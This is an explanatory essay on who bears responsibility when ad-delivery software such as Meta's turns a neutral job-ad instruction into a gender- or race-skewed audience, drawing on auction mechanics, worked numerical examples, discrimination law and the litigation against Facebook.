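# Who Is Responsible When an AI Platform Turns a Neutral Instruction into a Discriminatory Result

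## How a neutral instruction can produce a skewed result

Companies often give a task to an AI system run by another company and let that system decide the details. Online advertising is the best-documented case. An employer gives a platform such as Facebook a job ad and specifies who may see it, and the platform's software chooses which of those people do. Researchers have found that the software can show a job ad mostly to men, or mostly to women, even when the employer asked to include everyone. Nobody requested that outcome, so lawyers, regulators and scholars disagree about who should be held responsible for it.

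Suppose a company needs warehouse supervisors and pays to advertise the job to all adults in its city. The company is the advertiser, or in broader AI terms the deployer, which is the party that gives the system its task. The platform is the firm that builds and runs the system. In this example it is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, because much of the published evidence concerns Meta. Some users scroll past the ad or click on it, while other adults in the city never see it. Those who never see it have the most to lose and are the least likely to notice. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), anyone can search the platform's public Ad Library for job ads, including ads that never reached them, but a person has to think to look there.

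The company's instruction is neutral because it does not name or target a protected group, meaning one covered by discrimination law, such as women or a racial minority.

### Targeting and delivery

Targeting is the stage at which an advertiser chooses who may see an ad. On Meta's platforms, advertisers can generally choose by location, age, gender, language or interests, or upload a list of people they already know. Under changes that began with a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations, Meta stopped employers from targeting by gender or age, and any location they choose must have a radius of at least 15 miles. These rules prevent the most obvious kind of discrimination, in which an employer chooses to show a job ad only to men.

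Delivery is the stage at which the platform decides which eligible people see the ad. It happens each time someone scrolls towards an empty ad slot, which the platform has a fraction of a second to fill. Engineers at Meta (2024) described the first step, called retrieval, in which a learned model cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand that seem relevant to that person. If the model drops the warehouse ad at this step, the ad never reaches the auction for that slot, even if the person is eligible to see it.

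More elaborate models then rank the ads that remain. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes two models that do this work. One turns thousands of a person's past views, clicks and purchases into a compact summary in advance. A faster model combines that summary with the particular ad when the slot opens. Such software is an optimizer, meaning that it learns from data which choices best serve a set objective and makes them.

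The employer picks the objective. As Ali, Korolova and colleagues explain in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), an advertiser on Facebook could ask for as many views as possible, for clicks, or for sales that follow from clicks. So the employer gives two instructions. "All adults in the city" determines who is eligible to see the ad, and "Get me clicks" tells the platform which of those adults to look for. The second instruction therefore also affects who sees the ad, although it doesn't mention men or women.

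### The auction

Every ad that survives the earlier steps enters an auction for the slot. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that determines the winner:

**Total Value = Advertiser Bid × Estimated Action Rate + Ad Quality Score**

The advertiser bid is the price put on one desired action, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this particular person will take that action. Multiplying them gives the expected value to the advertiser of showing this person the ad once. The quality score then raises or lowers the total based on signs of the ad's quality, such as how many viewers hid it and whether its wording is sensational. The platform shows the ad with the highest total. Engineers at Meta sometimes write the same sum more briefly. *Towards Fairness in Personalized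 Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) adds an "advertiser bid" to a "quality bid", where the advertiser bid is already the money value of one impression (one showing of the ad).

The platform's models produce two of the three terms, the action rate and the quality score. It is less clear who sets the bid. Meta describes it as the amount the advertiser is willing to pay, but Meta's *Bid Strategy*, a page of instructions for developers, describes an option under which Meta bids automatically and the advertiser has no control over cost. Other options let the advertiser cap the bid or name a target cost per action, though Meta does not guarantee that it will keep to the target. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms and that advertisers cannot see them. That seems right for the bid entered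 in any single auction, but an employer who sets a cap or a small budget still limits how high the platform can bid.

In the warehouse example, the bid is $10 per click and the ad's quality score is 0.02. The platform's model predicts that men will click on the ad 1.2% of the time and women 0.8%. These figures are averages, since in practice the model scores each person separately. The ad is worth 10 × 0.012 + 0.02 = 0.14 for a man and 10 × 0.008 + 0.02 = 0.10 for a woman.

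Whether that is enough depends on the other ads. Suppose the value of the best rival ad varies across auctions and is spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.16. The warehouse ad wins whenever its own value is higher. Its value for men is 0.14, which is three quarters of the way up that range, so it wins three quarters of the auctions to reach men. Its value for women is 0.10, so it wins only a quarter of the auctions to reach them.

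| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions entered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Predicted action rate | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Total value of the ad | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Share of auctions won | 75% | 25% |
| Times the ad appears | 750 | 250 |
| Expected clicks | 9 | 2 |

The pool of people eligible to see the ad was half men and half women, but the audience that saw it was 75% male. This difference between the make-up of an ad's audience and a stated baseline, here the eligible pool, is called delivery skew. It arose even though the employer asked for all adults and the platform applied the same formula to everyone.

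The skew in the audience is also much larger than the gap in the predictions. The model predicted that men were one and a half times as likely as women to click, but men saw the ad three times as often. Each auction has only one winner, and the rival ads in this example have similar values, so a slightly lower value makes the ad lose many more auctions. If those rival values were spread evenly from 0 to 0.20, the ad would win 70% of auctions for men and 50% for women, and its audience would be about 58% male. The same predictions can therefore produce a mild or a severe skew, depending on the competing ads.

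If the predictions are accurate, the employer benefits from the skewed audience, which yields 11 expected clicks per thousand views, compared with 10 if the platform had shown the ad to 500 men and 500 women. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, report from earlier work by Baumann and colleagues that when groups click at different rates, equal delivery somewhat reduces performance even if the predictions are perfect. The optimizer in the example has not malfunctioned. It is delivering one more expected click per thousand views, as the employer asked, by showing the ad to half as many women.

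These figures describe an auction with no correction for skew. According to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta extended to US job ads in October 2023 a system that adjusts bids to bring the audience that sees an ad closer to the eligible audience.

### Where the skew can come from

The example took the two click rates as given. In practice, the model estimates them largely from past behaviour, such as who clicked on similar ads, followed certain pages or installed certain apps. It can do this without data on anyone's sex. Meta said in 2023 that it was removing inputs that identify protected characteristics from the models that deliver job ads in the United States and Canada. But if men and women tend to follow different pages, a model that uses only the pages will still give them different average scores.

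Those scores may be right or wrong, and Meta separates the two cases. A model trained on too narrow a set of data may underestimate a group's interest, so that the group is shown too few ads. A model may also predict correctly and still reproduce an old inequality, for instance if women click less on ads for physics jobs because they have had fewer role models in physics. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. In the example, the platform predicts two clicks from the 250 times a woman sees the ad. One more click would raise the observed rate from 0.8% to 1.2%, the same as the men's, so the campaign itself gives very little evidence on whether the original prediction was fair to women.

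A new ad has no clicks to learn from, so the platform's software also uses the ad's content. Meta reports that features drawn from content help most with new ads and with advertisers who have little history. Ali and colleagues concluded from controlled trials on Facebook that software was probably classifying images automatically and using the results to decide who saw each ad. An employer who illustrates the warehouse job with a man in a hard hat may have no view about who should apply, but the platform's software may still infer from the photograph that the ad is more relevant to men.

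Rival advertisers can skew the audience even if the model predicts that men and women are equally likely to click. If both click rates are 1%, the ad is worth 0.12 for everyone. Suppose rival bids for men still range from 0.08 to 0.16, but shops that want female customers raise the range for women to 0.10 to 0.18. The warehouse ad then wins half its auctions for men and a quarter for women, so two thirds of its audience is male. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) proposed this explanation in *Algorithmic Bias?* for an ad about careers in science and engineering that reached more men than women. They suggested that retailers pay more to reach women because women control much household spending.

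The employer's budget determines how much these prices matter. A platform seeking the most clicks for the money will buy the cheapest ones first, so if women cost more to reach, a small budget may run out before the ad reaches many of them. A higher bid can reduce the skew. In the original example, raising the bid from $10 to $15 lifts the ad's value to 0.20 for men and 0.14 for women. The ad then wins every auction for men and three quarters of those for women, and the male share of the audience falls from 75% to about 57%. An employer that spends less can therefore end up with a more skewed audience than one that spends more, without ever considering the applicants' sex.

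Corpus and Koenecke list predicted relevance, competition and differing rates of engagement as core causes of skew on advertising platforms generally, not only on Meta. They worked with a US state agency that wanted its Google ads for small-business support to be split evenly between men and women, but the ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male.

### The legal terms

Four terms recur in arguments about cases like this one.

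In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex or race, and it generally requires intent. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) gives the example of an employer who dislikes having women in the workplace and so hires a man.

In US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral in form but does disproportionate and unjustified harm to a protected group, regardless of intent (Congressional Research Service, *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?*, 2025). A practice that does disproportionate harm can still be lawful if it serves a substantial and important interest and no less discriminatory design is available, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026).

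Indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without an objective justification. A complainant does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

Section 230, a US statute from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. The statute does not protect a service from liability for content the service developed itself or for activities unrelated to other people's content (Congressional Research Service, *Section 230*).

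### Three senses of responsibility

Being responsible for the 75/25 audience can mean having caused it, being to blame for it, or being legally liable for it, and the answer to who is responsible may differ for each meaning.

A party causes the skew, in the ordinary sense, if the audience would have been more even without its actions. Several parties meet this test. In the original example, the audience would have been equal if the platform's model had predicted equal click rates. The employer could have asked for views instead of clicks, or bid more. Users whose earlier clicks trained the model also contributed to the skew. In the version where female viewers cost more to reach, the shops that bid for those viewers contributed too.

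Blame usually depends on what a party knew or should have known and whether it could reasonably have acted differently, as well as on whether it helped cause the result. Nobody would blame a shampoo company for outbidding a warehouse for ad space. The employer is easier to blame, and its responsibility may change over time. Ali and colleagues noted that Facebook showed advertisers the age and gender breakdown of their audience while an ad was running, but not the breakdown by race. An employer who sees on the first morning that the audience is 75% men has done nothing wrong yet, but one who sees the same figure for a month and doesn't change the campaign is harder to excuse. The platform knows more than any employer about how its models work, but it may have had no reason to look at this particular ad.

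Legal liability depends on what a court can order under a particular statute, and it does not always match blame. A defendant who meant no harm may still be liable for disparate impact. A platform that contributed to the harm may escape liability if Section 230 applies, even though many people would blame it.

Early studies of skewed ads considered both cause and fault, as two quoted by Lambrecht and Tucker show. Datta and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they could not determine who had caused the pattern they found in Google's ads. Sweeney, who found ads suggesting arrest records next to names common among Black Americans, asked in 2013 whether the advertiser, Google or society was at fault. A full causal account would have answered Datta and colleagues' question but not Sweeney's, because someone would still have had to decide what each party should have done. Lambrecht and Tucker warn that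 a skewed outcome may reveal nothing about anyone's intentions, and advise regulators to look at the economics of the auction before accusing either the platform or the advertiser of discrimination.

There are four main views on who is responsible for the warehouse ad. Some people hold the platform responsible, because its software picked the viewers and no one else can change that software. Others see the platform as a neutral intermediary that applies one rule to every ad and passes on the habits of its users and the prices its advertisers will pay. A third group holds the deployer responsible, because the employer chose this way of recruiting, benefits from it and owes applicants equal treatment whatever tools it uses. A fourth group divides responsibility along the AI supply chain, meaning all the firms whose components and decisions together produce the result. Each firm's share depends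 on what it could have known and changed.

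## The view that the platform is responsible

Many civil rights organisations argue that a platform should be held responsible when its software turns a neutral instruction into a skewed audience. Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, agrees. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which began legal action against Facebook in 2019, and the Justice Department, which took over the case, also held this view. Researchers who audit ad delivery have supplied much of the evidence.

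People who hold this view make four arguments, often without distinguishing them: the platform alone chooses who sees the ad, it alone holds the data that would reveal a skew, it profits from the optimization, and it can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else.

### Control over delivery

Samantha Liapes sued Facebook in California, alleging that it kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. In the 2023 *Brief of Amici Curiae Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law*, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and Upturn told the appeal court that Facebook alone controls the output of the delivery stage. They relied partly on an audit by Ali and colleagues, who had found that Facebook could deliver an ad to a significantly different audience from the one its advertiser intended. *Why Facebook's Ad Platform shouldn't be fully immunized by Section 230*, by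 Rieke, Duarte and Koepke, similarly summarises Upturn's own brief as saying that Facebook takes part in delivery "independently of its advertisers".

Facebook had compared its tools to placing an ad for women's clothes in *Vogue*. The groups replied that a man who wants to see that ad can pick up the magazine, whereas a user whom Facebook passes over has no similar option and may never learn that the ad existed. That is a good answer, but the groups overstate it when they describe a bright-line rule under which people outside the selected group never see the ad. This is true when an advertiser excludes women at the targeting stage, while delivery changes the odds that women will see the ad. In the warehouse example, the ad still appeared to women 250 times.

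An employer who tries to correct the skew may not succeed. In HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* against Facebook, officials alleged that even an advertiser who deliberately targeted an underrepresented group might fail to reach it, because the system generally withholds an ad from people it rates as unlikely to respond. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, recounts that a construction workers' union bought ads featuring women, with neutral targeting, and Facebook still delivered them to an audience that was two-thirds male. (Brody led the legal team that developed the case in the title, which concerns college ads.)

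Still, "alone" is too strong, since the employer's objective and bid affect the audience, and so do rival advertisers' bids. But Meta no longer lets employers target by gender, a rule meant to stop them from discriminating. Employers therefore cannot buy one campaign for men and another for women and split the money evenly, which was their most direct way of evening out the audience. This leaves more of the control with the platform.

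### The data

The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) against Meta describes what the company knew about its users. Everyone who joined Facebook had to state their sex or preferred pronoun. Facebook also recorded which groups people joined, some with names such as "Single Black Mothers", and what skin colour they chose for their cartoon avatars. It collected data on their purchases and movements away from the site, and the same kinds of information about their friends.

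An employer sees very little of this. The warehouse employer could learn from Facebook's reports that most people who saw its ad were men, but it had no such report on race. The argument from data is therefore much stronger for race than for sex. Even for sex, the employer sees only the result and cannot tell whether a mistaken prediction or a rival's high bid produced it.

Officials also had trouble getting the data. Facebook complained that HUD had "insisted on access to sensitive information" without adequate safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *US charges Facebook with high-tech housing discrimination* (2019). Privacy is a real reason not to give user data to advertisers or the government, but if the platform withholds the data, nobody else can check it for a skew.

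### Profit

Facebook received about $114.9 billion from advertising in 2021, according to the Justice Department, and it earns that money by steering ads towards the people it expects to respond. In the warehouse example, if the employer pays its full $10 bid for each click, the skewed audience brings the platform $110 per thousand views, compared with $100 from an even audience. According to a 2016 Facebook help page quoted by HUD, if men were cheaper and easier to reach than women, Facebook would "automatically spend more" of the advertiser's budget on men.

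The argument that the platform profits is the weakest of the four as a claim about who deserves blame, because the employer gains from the extra click too. It works better as a claim about incentives. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) argues that US judges and lawmakers were wrong to assume that market pressure would make platforms police harm voluntarily. The paper is about bad actors, such as merchants who sell dangerous helmets, and an employer with a neutral job ad is not one, but the incentive problem seems to apply here too. A woman who never sees the warehouse ad doesn't know she has anything to complain about, and the employer is happy with its clicks, so neither gives the platform a commercial reason to change.

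### The cheapest cost avoider

The argument about prevention comes from the economics of accident law. Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of that field, proposed that courts focus less on fault and put the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of injuries and their prevention, of spreading losses, and of administering the system.

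Calabresi and J.T. Hirschoff put the test precisely in 1972. A court asks which party is in the best position to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and then to act on the answer. This differs from the usual test for negligence, under which the court does the weighing itself. On a well-known formula from 1947, a defendant is negligent if

**B < P × L**

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. Under Calabresi's test the court leaves that calculation to the party it holds liable. That party will pay for the precaution if it costs less than the accidents, and will otherwise pay for the accidents.

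A platform with millions of advertisers is a strong candidate for responsibility under this test. Suppose, with invented figures, that employers run a million job ads a year and would spend $50 of staff time per ad checking who saw it, or $50 million in total. If the platform could build and run a single correction covering every job ad for $20 million, it would be the cheaper avoider, and would remain so as long as there were more than 400,000 ads. The result depends mostly on scale, so it could easily go the other way on a small job board with 5,000 ads, where the employers' checks would cost only $250,000. Even after spending $50 million, the employers on the large platform would only know about the skew, and the platform would still control most of the means of correcting it.

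Evening out the warehouse ad's audience also loses one expected click per thousand views, worth $10 at the employer's bid. But that loss is the same whoever arranges the correction, so it doesn't affect who the cheapest avoider is. And a platform can spread its costs across all its advertisers by raising prices slightly, much as Calabresi expected manufacturers to do.

The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey has applied the idea to online marketplaces where people buy defective products, arguing that the marketplaces are better able to prevent the harm. The idea fits discrimination less well, because a firm that is liable under Calabresi's test may decide that paying for accidents is cheaper than preventing them, whereas civil rights law usually aims to stop discrimination. It is also hard to put a price on a job that someone never heard about. As Pardolesi and Tassone stress, Calabresi did not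 treat efficiency as the overriding value. He wanted courts to consider it together with justice and fairness. His test is more useful for deciding who should address a skew than for deciding how much skew to allow.

A liable platform might also overreact. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, gives the example of a factory that is liable for pollution because it knows and controls its machinery. The society warns that fear of liability can lead manufacturers to spend too much on safety and pass the cost on to customers. A platform could similarly charge more for job ads, or stop carrying them.

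### The 2019 charge and the 2022 complaint

HUD based its March 2019 charge against Facebook mainly on the argument from control. It brought the charge under the Fair Housing Act, which covers housing ads, so the charge could not have dealt with the warehouse ad. HUD treated targeting and delivery as separate phases. It alleged that, at the targeting phase, Facebook had given advertisers tools to exclude people, including a button for leaving out men or women and a map on which they could draw a red line around an area. Advertisers still had to decide to use these tools.

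HUD alleged that Facebook itself considered sex, and close proxies for other protected traits, when deciding who would see an ad and what each showing would cost, even if the advertiser wanted a broad audience. Facebook allegedly grouped people who liked similar pages and presumed that they shared an interest in housing ads. HUD argued that Facebook's ad delivery mechanisms therefore "function just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users" by protected class.

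HUD made this case using an existing housing regulation, which prohibited choosing media or locations for ads in a way that denied information to part of the market because of race or sex. Its drafters presumably had newspapers and billboards in mind, but HUD applied it to a company that chooses individually who sees each ad.

The charge contained little evidence specifically about delivery. HUD cited housing ads with audiences of tens of thousands that were nearly all men or nearly all women, but an advertiser would get the same result by pressing the exclusion button.

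The Justice Department filed much better evidence in June 2022, after Facebook chose to take the dispute to federal court. Its complaint covered the categories Facebook offered to advertisers, a "lookalike" tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and how Facebook delivered ads. To test delivery, the government ran more than 150 real ads for houses in two neighbouring towns, one more than 60% Black and the other more than 90% White. The eligible audience contained equal numbers of Black and White people, matched for income, sex and age, who lived near the towns but not in them. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times, disproportionately showing homes in the mostly White town to White users and homes in the mostly Black town to Black users. The department called the steering substantial and highly statistically significant, but did not give its size.

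The department alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. For disparate treatment, it argued that Facebook had deliberately fed its algorithms data on protected traits and knowingly left the output uncorrected. According to the department, Facebook recognised in 2018 that ad delivery would reintroduce bias even if the company removed protected traits from advertisers' options. For disparate impact, the department argued that the skew had no adequate justification and that Facebook could have served its interests by less discriminatory means.

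The complaint also described how old targeting can affect present delivery. Until 2019, housing advertisers could exclude people by protected traits. Those people never saw the ads, so they could not click on them. A model trained on the clicks would underestimate their interest and show them fewer housing ads later, even if advertisers had stopped excluding them. If that is right, the platform bears more responsibility than one that merely learned from its users' habits, because it supplied the tools that distorted the data.

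No court ruled on any of this. Meta settled at once and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System. In its 2022 agreement with the Justice Department, it denied liability and all wrongdoing.

### What the platform doesn't know and didn't choose

A platform cannot know what every job requires. The warehouse job might call for a forklift licence, which the employer would know but the platform might not. If most licence holders in the city are men, a mostly male audience may be partly reasonable.

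Defenders of platform responsibility can reply that advertisers must declare ads for housing, jobs and credit, so the platform knows which ads need care, at least when advertisers declare them properly. ProPublica reported that Facebook set up a separate portal for these ads in 2019. But the Justice Department alleged that Facebook had no effective way to ensure it identified housing ads. A better reply is that showing someone an ad is not the same as hiring them.

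The employer can still check licences when people apply, so the eligible audience is a workable baseline for most jobs. When a job needs a rare qualification, the platform has to rely on the employer to say so.

The other difficulty is that advertisers pick the objectives the platform pursues, though a request for clicks doesn't settle which data the platform should use or whether it should limit the skew. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica after the settlement that feasibility had never been the obstacle: "It's a question of will." Meta's agreement to build a correction is weak evidence that the correction will work, but it suggests that Meta could have acted while still pursuing its advertisers' objectives.

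This reply is most convincing when the skew comes from mistaken predictions, because correcting them would also bring the employer more clicks. If the predictions are accurate, the platform can even out the audience only by giving up some of the clicks the employer asked for. Brody thinks it should do so anyway, and cites a 1950 Supreme Court decision on segregated railway dining. The court held that a railway can't justify refusing to serve a passenger by showing that, on average, people like him are served. Similarly, an accurate average for women doesn't help a woman who would have applied for the warehouse job. This gives the platform a reason to depart from the instruction, but it doesn't show that the instruction played no part in the skew.

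### If advertisers had the same data

If Meta gave every employer all the data it holds, including estimates of viewers' race and the predictions behind each auction, the argument from data would no longer apply. An employer who ignored a skew would then be more to blame than before. The argument from control would still apply, because the employer could see which women the platform had passed over but could not make it show them the ad. The argument from profit would be unchanged, including its weakness that the employer profits too.

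The argument that the platform can prevent a skew more easily than employers can would still partly hold. Employers could now weigh the downsides of a skew as well as the platform can, and better where a job has unusual requirements. But a million employers would each have to do the analysis, and they would still depend on the platform to act on most of what they found.

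## The view that the platform is a neutral intermediary

A person can accept that the platform's software chooses who sees an ad and still argue that the platform is not responsible for a skewed audience, because it offers the same tools to every lawful advertiser.

Much of the published case for this view followed a 2023 ruling by a California appeal court. The court let Samantha Liapes go ahead with a claim over insurance ads under the Unruh Act, a state law against discrimination by businesses. NetChoice (2023), a trade association for internet companies, asked the state's supreme court to review the ruling, as did the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, in its *Amicus Letter Supporting Review in Liapes v Facebook*. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, called the court's conclusion shocking. These critics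 wrote mainly about targeting, and some of their arguments fit the warehouse ad poorly because that employer excluded nobody.

### Relevance

Defenders of this view first point to the benefits of matching ads to people. NetChoice argued that targeted ads help a market "clear" because the people who want a product end up buying it. This reduces deadweight loss, the value lost when a sale that would have benefited both sides never happens.

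In a public statement, NetChoice gave the examples of a women's prayer group and a seller of men's orthopaedic shoes. Neither has much reason to pay to reach everyone, and most of the people they leave out would not want the ads. Targeting also helps small businesses by making it affordable to find customers. Advertising pays for free services and supports bloggers and artists, so if ads worked less well, users might have to pay for what is now free.

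In the warehouse example, the gain was one extra click per thousand views. That is small for one ad, but a platform repeats it across millions of ads.

### No right to see an ad

The California court called what happened to Liapes "ad denial". Goldman objected that this phrase assumes consumers are entitled to receive every ad, "which they plainly are not". With tens of millions of ads competing for each slot, everyone misses nearly all of them. Goldman also found it implausible that someone who wanted life insurance would look for it by clicking around Facebook and hoping for an ad.

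All of this is true, but Liapes did not need to claim otherwise. Nobody is entitled to a particular job either, but an employer still may not turn someone down because of her race.

Vargas, a disabled Hispanic woman raising two children alone in New York, searched for homes on Facebook beside a white friend who used the same search terms. She alleged that the friend saw more ads, and for better locations. Goldman's *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads* reports that the trial judge dismissed her complaint in 2021, partly because she couldn't show that any suitable ads existed. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), reasoning that she couldn't be expected to identify ads that Facebook had allegedly hidden from her. It relied on a 1982 Supreme Court decision that let testers, people who pose as home-seekers to check for discrimination, sue for truthful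 information about housing. The Ninth Circuit decided only that Vargas could bring her claim, and something other than discrimination may explain what she saw. But a person can evidently have a legal interest in information about housing without being entitled to see any particular ad.

### A tool open to every advertiser

Meta restated the neutral-tool argument in June 2026, when the Consumer Federation of America sued it over scam ads. In the *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), Meta's lawyers argued that it merely supplied "content-neutral ad tools" that other people used to spread their own material. They argued that algorithms that target content to users likewise help other people communicate.

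ICLE compared the platform to a hammer company, which nobody accuses of intending the assaults that some customers commit. It named advertisers as the primary actors because they choose whether and how to use the targeting tools. It also drew on Calabresi's economics, but reached the opposite conclusion from those who think the platform can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It argued that an intermediary should be liable only if the benefit outweighs the loss of lawful activity that liability would cause. Facebook knows little about the motives behind millions of campaigns, so it might respond to liability by withdrawing useful tools from everyone. ICLE would limit Facebook's duties to feasible steps, such as removing an unlawfully exclusionary ad when someone reports it.

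The neutral-intermediary view is persuasive when an advertiser ticks a box to exclude women, but much less so for the warehouse ad. The employer's motives don't matter there, because its instruction was neutral and the relevant facts are about the audience, which Facebook can measure. Unlike a hammer company, which doesn't control how its hammers are used, the platform chooses who sees each ad. Removing the ad after a complaint wouldn't help, since women still wouldn't see it and men would no longer see it either.

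### How far liability would reach

ICLE called the appeal court's approach a "boundless theory of liability". With so many advertisers, users and auctions, some correlation between an ad's audience and a protected trait is probably inevitable, even if nobody means to exclude anyone. Goldman read the ruling as a threat to every ad network because the judges seemed to infer an intent to discriminate merely from using age or gender to deliver ads.

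The argument from scale is a good reason to ignore small gaps between the numbers of men and women who see an ad, but not large ones. Suppose an ad has 1,000 views, and each is equally likely to go to a man or a woman. About one time in twenty, chance will put the male share below 47% or above 53%. Among a million such ads, roughly 50,000 would look slightly skewed by chance, but chance would almost never produce an audience that was 75% male.

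### A careers ad in 191 countries

A large skew that nobody intended is a harder case. In *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling*, a comment on the Vargas appeal, Goldman imagined advertisers who selected no demographic criteria and an algorithm that still delivered their ads in a discriminatory way. The advertisers would have done nothing wrong, so either Facebook "added the 'illegality' or no one is responsible". People who regard the platform as neutral need the second possibility to be credible, and their best evidence for it is Lambrecht and Tucker's study.

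The two economists worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Its Facebook ad consisted of a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". They ran a separate campaign in each of 191 countries, always open to both men and women over 18. The website initially bid up to 20 cents per click. In 29 countries, mostly richer ones, the ad had reached fewer than 5,000 people after a week, so the website raised its bid there to as much as 60 cents.

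Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28% more for men. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with men receiving 45% more views than women. Yet women who saw the ad were more likely to click on it, with an average click rate of 0.167% compared with 0.131% for men.

Lambrecht and Tucker considered several explanations before turning to price. Women were not scarce on Facebook, and they were more active there than men. In the United States, Facebook offered advertisers 33 million women interested in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men. The gap in the number of people reached did not vary significantly with World Bank measures of women's work, schooling and legal equality, though it might have if the software had learned local prejudices. That test was fairly weak, because the equality index covered only 42 countries.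 When they counted views instead of people, the gap was larger in countries where more women worked and smaller in those where more girls had secondary schooling. Only the schooling result fits an explanation based on prejudice.

They then collected the bids that Facebook recommended for reaching each group. The recommendations averaged 45 cents per click and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, with the clearest difference between the ages of 25 and 44. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to add something to their cart, which may explain the higher bids.

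Equal prices per click can be consistent with this, because an advertiser pays only for the auctions it wins. The website paid almost exactly the same price per click for both sexes, 12.086 cents for men and 12.087 for women. Suppose it bids 20 cents and pays whatever the runner-up bid. The best rival bids for three men are 10, 14 and 18 cents, and for three equally interested women they are 10, 18 and 30 cents. The website reaches all three men but only two of the women, and pays an average of 14 cents for each group.

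This skew, like the one that rival bids caused for the warehouse ad, can arise without a stereotype about women and science. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) reports a similar result from a simulation of ads for entertainment jobs, where half the workforce is female. When clicks from women cost 10% more on average, equal bids guaranteed a disproportionately male audience, especially on a small budget.

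### How much the prices explain

Lambrecht and Tucker describe their evidence on rival bids as suggestive, not conclusive. They could not see Facebook's predictions. Women's higher click rate shows that Facebook had not correctly predicted a lack of interest, but it could have predicted one by mistake. If the software underestimated women's interest, it would have shown the ad only to the women with the strongest signs of interest, who would then have clicked more often than the men. The click rates fit that explanation as well as they fit the one about prices.

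The economists also ran smaller US campaigns on three other platforms. Men saw the ad more often on all of them.

| Platform | Shown to men | Shown to women | Click rate (men / women) | Price per click (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 0.131% / 0.167% | $0.12 / $0.12 |
| Google | 38,000 | 26,817 | 0.97% / 1.71% | $0.19 / $0.20 |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 0.59% / 0.27% | $0.95 / $1.74 |
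| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | Not available | Not available |

The Google figures fit the price explanation well. A thousand views cost about $3.42 for women and $1.84 for men. On Instagram, clicks by women cost far more than clicks by men because women clicked less than half as often, but a thousand views cost less, at about $4.70 for women and $5.60 for men. Views by women were cheaper on Twitter too. These figures don't refute the price explanation, because they leave out the auctions that the website lost. But on Instagram, a low prediction of women's interest could explain the gap in who saw the ad just as well.

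Another difficulty is that prices seem less likely to explain the gap among teenagers. In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) ran 101 simultaneous campaigns, one for each high school they targeted. Girls received 24 fewer views than boys on average, even though girls aged 18 and 19 were more likely to click. In Lambrecht and Tucker's data, Facebook recommended no higher bid for girls aged 13 to 17, and hardly any more for women aged 18 to 24.

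*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) compared pairs of similar job ads that faced much the same competition. It still found a gender skew for delivery driver ads on Facebook, though not on LinkedIn. Rival bids can produce a skew on their own, but they are probably not the only cause.

### A market designed by the platform

Even where rival bids explain a skew, the platform wrote the rules for the auction. It puts job ads and shoe ads in competition for the same slot, and decides how to score them and who may target whom. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the imbalance with a campaign aimed at one sex, Facebook refused the ad because its rules did not let job ads exclude either gender. Shops could still target women and push up the price of reaching them.

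A platform that forbids the employer's remedy could offer its own. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested an option to divide an ad's views equally between groups, and the cost may be tolerable. *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (2019) modelled advertisers who sought approximate parity without any change to Google's auction, and found the cost "manageable" in the more realistic settings.

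The price explanation also weakens the argument from relevance. Women were more likely than men to click on the STEM ad when they saw it, yet Facebook showed it to them less. An auction measures what advertisers will pay, which may be quite different from what an ad is worth to the person who sees it. This weakens the reply that the auction still put the ad slots for reaching women to their most valuable use because the shops valued them more.

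According to Brody, Meta also maintains that discrepancies will even out at scale. Random discrepancies should, but a higher price for women's attention skews every job ad in the same direction, so running more ads won't cancel it. A woman who isn't shown the warehouse ad sees another ad in that slot, more likely one for shoes.

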